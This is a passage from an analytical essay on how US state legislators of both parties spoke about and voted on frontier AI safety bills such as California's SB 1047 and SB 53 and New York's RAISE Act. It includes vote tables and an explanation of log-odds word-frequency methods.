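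The source of the lobbying money limits what the sponsors' language can show about Republicans, though it has no bearing on whether a safety plan would prevent a disaster, and the bills' opponents had lobbyists too. Doris used almost the same sentence about AI's creators struggling to control it in Michigan and in Nebraska, and his colleague Scott Wisor helped Fiefia present HB 286. Phrases that recur from state to state may have come from the advocates. The sponsors' emphasis is better evidence, because Doris dwelt on hacking and bioweapons while Storer gave them a sentence or two and returned to children.

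Republicans were not the only legislators to combine catastrophic risk with child safety. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* counted Illinois, where Democrats control the legislature, among the four states with such bills in 2026. Illinois enacted the catastrophe provisions but not the child protection plan, while the Republican states that kept any provisions kept the protections for children.

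### Democrats in the same rooms

Democrats in these legislatures mostly supported the Republican bills but said little about them. In Utah, Doug Owens, a Democrat, moved to adopt Fiefia's revised text and to approve it, but the minutes record no reasons. In Tennessee, one Democrat, Jason Powell, joined 15 Republicans in sponsoring the House bill. Republicans hold 75 seats in that chamber, so at least 19 of the 94 members who voted for the bill must have been Democrats.

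George Dungan, a Democrat on the Nebraska committee, gave the most detailed response, asking Storer whether the legislature could constitutionally let the attorney general redefine terms such as "frontier model" every year. Ronak Daylami had raised a similar complaint about SB 1047 on behalf of business, but Dungan wanted to protect Storer's bill from a court challenge. Storer answered that the power covered only a few definitions and that she was open to suggestions. Dungan said he didn't want an accidental constitutional flaw in "a bill that otherwise works, I think, pretty well".

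## Whether the vocabulary divides by party

In Nebraska, George Dungan, a Democrat, questioned a Republican's frontier AI bill. In California and New York, Democrats usually presented the bills and Republicans asked the questions, so a listener there could easily conclude that the parties have different vocabularies for catastrophic AI risk.

That conclusion combines three questions: whether Democrats and Republicans use different words, whether members of the same party differ among themselves, and whether what legislators say predicts how they vote. In these debates, word choice depends more on the speaker's role than on party, and each party has a clear exception. What legislators say is a poor guide to how they vote, mainly because most of them don't speak.

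### Nineteen legislators

The table sorts nineteen legislators who spoke about SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Advocates presented a bill or asked colleagues to vote for it, and questioners mainly pressed its sponsor or raised doubts. Deciding which frame a legislator used takes judgment, so another reader might change a few rows.

| Legislator | Party | Bill | Role | Position | Main frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
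| Scott Wiener | D | SB 1047, SB 53 | Advocate (author) | For | Light touch; companies' own promises; innovation |
| Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | D | SB 1047, SB 53 | Advocate (committee chair) | For | Preventing catastrophe; reasonable duties; CalCompute |
| Steve Bennett | D | SB 1047 | Advocate (presenter) | For | Light touch; size of the danger |
| Jim Wood | D | SB 1047 | Advocate | For | Congress's delay; modest bill |
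| Rick Chavez Zbur | D | SB 1047 | Advocate | For | Mass casualties; light touch; Congress |
| Al Muratsuchi | D | SB 1047 | Advocate | For | Existential threat; guardrails; Congress |
| Devon Mathis | R | SB 1047 | Advocate | For | Corporate responsibility; safeguards |
| Jacqui Irwin | D | SB 1047 | Questioner | Voted no | Waiting; innovation; state expertise |
| Josh Hoover | R | SB 1047 | Questioner | Voted no | Balance of risks and benefits |
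| Joe Patterson | R | SB 1047, SB 53 | Questioner | Voted no, then did not vote | Innovation; uncertainty; liability |
| Diane Dixon | R | SB 53 | Questioner | Voted aye | Innovation; worst case; lawbreakers |
| Patrick Ahrens | D | SB 53 | Advocate | For | Innovation; light touch |
| Alex Bores | D | RAISE | Advocate (sponsor) | For | Extreme cases; small burden |
| Andrew Gounardes | D | RAISE | Advocate (sponsor) | For | Weapons; guardrails |
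| Jake Blumencranz | R | RAISE | Questioner | Raised doubts | Arbitrary threshold |
| Daniel Norber | R | RAISE | Questioner | Raised doubts | Public fear; federal agencies |
| Lester Chang | R | RAISE | Questioner | Raised doubts | Doubt that AI will kill people |
| Brian Maher | R | RAISE | Questioner | Raised doubts | Burden on ordinary businesses |
| Mary Beth Walsh | R | RAISE | Questioner | Raised doubts | New York's AI industry; federal action |

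Nine of the ten Democrats were advocates, and eight of the nine Republicans were questioners. Party and role overlap so much that a phrase that looks Democratic may only be one people use when they want a bill to pass. For example, four Democrats in the table and no Republicans used "light touch" to recommend a bill, but Storer, a Republican with a bill of her own, used the phrase in Nebraska.

"Innovation" doesn't separate the parties either. When the Assembly debated SB 53 on September 12, 2025, the only speaker besides Bauer-Kahan, who presented it, was Patrick Ahrens, a Democrat who co-chaired the legislature's technology caucus. According to CalMatters, he said the worst thing legislators could do "would be to stifle innovation". He was asking for an aye vote, but a word count would group him with Dixon and Irwin, who had used the same phrase to raise doubts.

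Legislators in different parties and roles used some of the same metaphors. In June 2024 Wiener told the committee that SB 1047 "threads that needle" between acting too heavily and doing nothing, according to CalMatters. Fifteen months later Dixon said of SB 53 that the committee had been trying to "thread this needle" without damaging the technology.

### Mathis and Irwin

Only two of the nineteen have the role less common for their party, so they are the best evidence of whether the vocabulary differs by party or by role.

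Devon Mathis, from the San Joaquin Valley, was the only Republican who spoke on SB 1047 on the Assembly floor. In his speech, about 250 words in CalMatters' transcript, he said the bill simply told companies that it was time to provide "corporate social responsibility". He said companies that wanted to guard their secrets could "go get a patent". He argued that society needed safeguards for a technology that "even learns from itself", and that the last thing it needed was for a power grid or water systems to go out.

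Most of this would have sounded natural coming from a Democrat, and "corporate social responsibility" is more familiar on the left. Mathis was more hostile to big tech than the four Democrats who spoke. But Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice had been just as hostile in June, when she accused big tech of "destructive fearmongering".

Remarks about Congress seem to divide by party among five of the speakers, but not when the sixth is included. All four Democrats said that Congress would not act, and Mathis, a Republican, did not mention Congress. But Patterson, also a Republican, had told the June hearing that he didn't know whether Congress would ever get around to acting.

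Mathis did not habitually vote with Democrats. According to the Journal of the California Assembly, he joined other Republicans that day in opposing bills on food labels, libraries and home loans for undocumented immigrants. He also voted against AB 2655, which required large online platforms to block or label deceptive AI-generated election content. His vote for SB 1047 therefore did not reflect a general liking for regulation or for AI bills. He was not running for re-election, which may have made it easier to break with his party.

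Jacqui Irwin, by contrast, was a Democrat who questioned a Democrat's bill. Her questions about waiting, innovation and staffing resembled the Republicans', but her language was less hostile than her vote. She called the proposed Frontier Model Division "a good idea" and suggested giving it fewer functions or drawing on the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

By August, amendments had removed the division, but Irwin still voted no, so the staffing problem can't have been her whole reason. She gave no other reason on the floor. In 2025 she voted for SB 53.

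Mathis sounded like the other advocates, and Irwin raised the same subjects as the Republican questioners. Both cases suggest that role explains vocabulary better than party does. But two people are weak evidence, because anything peculiar to either of them could produce the same result.

### Measuring a difference in words

Political scientists have better tools than reading for exceptions, but those tools need more text than these debates supply. *Fightin' Words* (Burt Monroe, Michael Colaresi and Kevin Quinn, 2008) sets out a common one, the log-odds ratio with a prior, which estimates how strongly a word is associated with one group of speakers rather than another and how much of the difference could be chance.

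The odds of a word are the number of times a group says it divided by the number of other words the group says. The log-odds ratio is the difference between the logarithms of the two groups' odds. A prior adds the same imaginary text to each group's speech, usually with words in the proportions of ordinary speech, so that one or two uses of a rare word don't produce a very large ratio.

Suppose group 1 says a word y₁ times in n₁ words, group 2 says it y₂ times in n₂ words, and the prior adds A words to each group, of which a are the word in question. Then:

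difference = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

The standard error is approximately the square root of 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a). Dividing the difference by the standard error gives a z-score. By convention, researchers treat a difference as unlikely to be due to chance if its z-score is above about 2 or below about −2.

In the floor debate on SB 1047, for example, Mathis said "tech" three times in about 250 words. The four Democrats said it once in roughly 1,500 words, when Bennett repeated the objection that the bill would favor big tech. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior adds 1,000 words to each side, including two uses of "tech."

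| | Without a prior | With the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Mathis's odds of saying "tech" | 3 to 247 | 5 to 1,245 |
| The Democrats' odds | 1 to 1,499 | 3 to 2,497 |
| Difference in log-odds | 2.90 | 1.21 |
| Standard error | 1.15 | 0.73 |
| z-score | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Adding the prior cuts Mathis's odds of saying "tech" from about 18 times the Democrats' to a little over three times, and the difference no longer passes the usual test. The finding rested on four words, so the small amount of imaginary text that the prior adds is enough to remove it.

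Even the smaller z-score overstates the evidence. The formula treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, but all three uses came from one man making one point. A fairer test shuffles the party labels among the speakers. With five speakers and one Republican label, Mathis would get that label by chance one time in five, so no word he favored could give a result less likely than that, however often he said it. "Tech" was also chosen as the example because it stood out, and a search through hundreds of words for the most lopsided one will always find something.

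In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (2019), a study of speech in Congress since 1873, Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Matt Taddy measured partisanship by how well an observer could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. Legislators choose from a huge number of phrases and say most of them rarely, so many phrases come from only one party by chance. An uncorrected measure counts those phrases as evidence of partisanship. When the economists assigned party labels to speakers at random, the uncorrected measure still showed large differences between the "parties".

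For example, if two parties each utter 100 phrases drawn at random from the same 1,000 equally common ones, the chance that a given phrase from one party also appears in the other's speech is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10 percent. Roughly nine in ten phrases would seem to belong to one party, even though both parties choose their phrases in the same way. The distortion shrinks as the amount of speech grows.

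One correction is to compare each speaker with party averages calculated from everyone else's speech. This is impossible for the floor debate on SB 1047 because Mathis was the only Republican who spoke, so there is no other Republican speech to average. A sound study of state legislators would have to pool many debates and include enough Republican sponsors and Democratic questioners to separate the effects of party and role. It would also have to keep a few talkative sponsors from dominating their party's results, since Bores alone spoke for much of a 90-minute debate.

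### How the parties voted

Votes are easier to count than frames, but the Journal of the California Assembly prints members' names without their parties. The table therefore combines the official California roll calls with members' party affiliations. For 2025, another vote from the same night provides a check. A motion to keep working past midnight carried 59–20, and the 20 members who voted no were exactly the chamber's 20 Republicans.

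| Assembly vote | Party | Aye | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 28, 2024 | Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| SB 1047, August 28, 2024 | Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| SB 53, September 12, 2025 | Democrats | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| SB 53, September 12, 2025 | Republicans | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Marie Waldron was the other Republican who voted for SB 1047. The seven Democrats who voted no were Jasmeet Bains, Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. Two of the nine Democrats who did not vote were away ill.

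California's 2025 frontier bill was milder than the 2024 one and more popular with both parties, but whether it was less partisan depends on how one counts the nine Republicans who didn't vote on it. Among members who voted, support rose from 87 to 100 percent of Democrats and from 18 to 36 percent of Republicans, so the gap between the parties narrowed slightly, from 69 points to 64. Among all members, support rose from 74 to 92 percent of Democrats and from 12 to 20 percent of Republicans, so the gap widened from 62 points to 72. Nonvoters matter because a bill needs 41 ayes to pass, so an abstention hurts it as much as a no.

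Wiener's other bills help show how partisan the votes on SB 1047 and SB 53 were. The day the Assembly voted on SB 1047, it also passed his SB 966, on the companies that manage prescription drug benefits, by 70–0, with 13 of the 17 Republicans in favor. The day it voted on SB 53, all 20 Republicans opposed his SB 63, which let Bay Area counties ask voters for a transit tax. Republicans were therefore not simply voting against Wiener. They supported his frontier bills much less than his drug bill, but were less united against SB 53 than against the transit tax bill.

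New York's Republicans were more favorable. A reported 24 of 46 Republicans in the Assembly voted for the RAISE Act. That fits the official total of 119–22, because the other 22 Republicans would account for every no vote. Even without that report, at least 16 of the ayes must have come from Republicans, because Democrats held only 103 seats. The Senate vote was 58–1. Only five of the 63 senators did not vote aye, so at least 17 of the 22 Republicans supported the bill.

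The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110–0. Democrats held 78 seats, so at least 32 of the 40 Republicans voted for the bill. In the Senate's earlier 52–5 vote, at least 12 of the 19 Republicans also voted for it.

### Opponents who did not speak

All five members who spoke in the Assembly floor debate on SB 1047 voted for it, but they were a small share of the 64 who voted. The other 43 members who voted aye and all 16 who voted no were silent. Since nearly three quarters of the silent voters supported the bill, silence wasn't a sign of opposition. In the debate on SB 53, both speakers also voted aye, and all seven members who voted no were silent.

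Irwin, Hoover and Patterson all raised doubts about SB 1047 when questioning it in committee in June 2024, and all three voted no in August. None of them had sounded certain to oppose it, however. Hoover told Wiener that they would probably agree AI carried "some inherent risks". Patterson said he was not saying he would oppose the bill, and that he didn't think what Wiener was trying to do was "crazy".

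According to FastDemocracy's bill history for SB 1047, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the privacy committee approved the bill 8–0. The next two Assembly committees approved it 9–1 and 11–3.

In 2025, members' questions predicted their votes even less well. Dixon questioned SB 53 harder than anyone else on the committee and finished by asking why the large platforms weren't taking a position on the bill. Wiener said he could not speak for them. The next day she voted aye. Patterson, who asked only about developers outside California, did not vote. Hoover asked nothing at that hearing and voted no.

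The late hour can't fully explain why the opponents of SB 53 kept quiet. Shortly before the debate, two of them, Alexandra Macedo and David Tangipa, had spoken against SB 295, a bill about companies that use shared algorithms to set prices. Macedo said it would hurt farmers and make a standard report on the wine grape harvest illegal. Tangipa cited the state Chamber of Commerce, which had called the bill a cost driver. The Chamber also opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, so both members could have cited its position in a speech against that bill too.

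A likely reason for the difference is that SB 295 had opponents in their districts and SB 53 did not. Macedo could list crops, from citrus to pistachios, whose growers wanted a no vote. Few voters in the Central Valley work for a company with a frontier model. A member who disliked SB 53 on principle could vote no without spending time arguing against it.

This doesn't explain why some Democrats opposed SB 1047 without speaking. Some of them, including Low, who represented part of Silicon Valley, had more technology workers among their voters than Macedo did. A speech would have meant publicly attacking a colleague's prominent bill, when opposing it silently had the same effect.

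### Party, role or strictness

Republican sponsors talked more about children than the Democrats Wiener and Bores did, but they too promised that their bills would place only light duties on large companies. A legislator's role explains this similarity better than party does. A sponsor of either party must persuade colleagues that the danger is serious and the bill is bearable, while a questioner looks for costs, unclear phrases and cases the bill fails to cover.

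Party helps decide who sponsors a bill and who questions it, however, and that role shapes much of what a legislator says. Democrats control the legislatures in California and New York, so most bills that reach the floor there are theirs, and Republicans do much of the questioning. In Nebraska, where Republicans hold most of the seats, Storer sponsored the bill and Dungan asked about the constitution.

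Dixon and Patterson belonged to the same party and had similar doubts about SB 53 but acted differently, so something else must explain votes. One obvious possibility is the strictness of the bill. A member could reasonably oppose SB 1047 and support SB 53, because only SB 1047 would have banned some releases.

Members who voted on both bills provide the best test. Twelve of the 16 who opposed SB 1047 were still in the Assembly a year later. The Democrats Irwin, Petrie-Norris and Valencia switched to aye on SB 53, as did the Republicans Dixon and Kate Sanchez. Five others did not vote, and only Hoover and Greg Wallis voted no again. Nobody switched from aye to no, which is the pattern we would expect if votes depended on strictness, since SB 53 was the less strict bill. Three of the four remaining Democratic opponents switched to aye, compared with two of the eight Republicans.

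But the politics had changed along with the text. SB 53 drew on a report from the governor's working group, and Bauer-Kahan told the Assembly that Anthropic supported it. She added that OpenAI was opposed but that "their own model recommends an aye vote". Democrats who had hesitated to send Newsom a bill he might veto had less reason to hesitate over one his administration had helped negotiate.

Two seats that changed hands make the pattern even less clear. In a Silicon Valley district, the Democrat Low voted against the stricter bill without speaking, while Low's Democratic successor, Ahrens, spoke and voted for the milder one. The Republican Mathis spoke and voted for the stricter bill, but Macedo, the Republican who took over that seat, voted against the milder one without speaking. Strictness can't explain Macedo's vote, because the two Republicans disagreed about whether the state should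 legislate on this at all.

The history of SB 1047 also fits the strictness explanation badly. No votes were cast against the bill in the first Assembly committee, but the share opposed was 10 percent in the second, 21 percent in the third and 25 percent on the floor. Meanwhile, Wiener accepted amendments that mostly softened the bill. A different group of legislators voted each time, but lobbying also grew and seems to have outweighed the concessions.

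Comparing states also weakens the explanation. The RAISE Act as passed in 2025 banned dangerous deployments, yet it won a larger share of Republicans in the New York Assembly than the milder SB 53 won in California. Illinois's SB 315 required yearly outside audits, which SB 53 did not. No Republican in the Illinois House voted against it, even though Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws months earlier.
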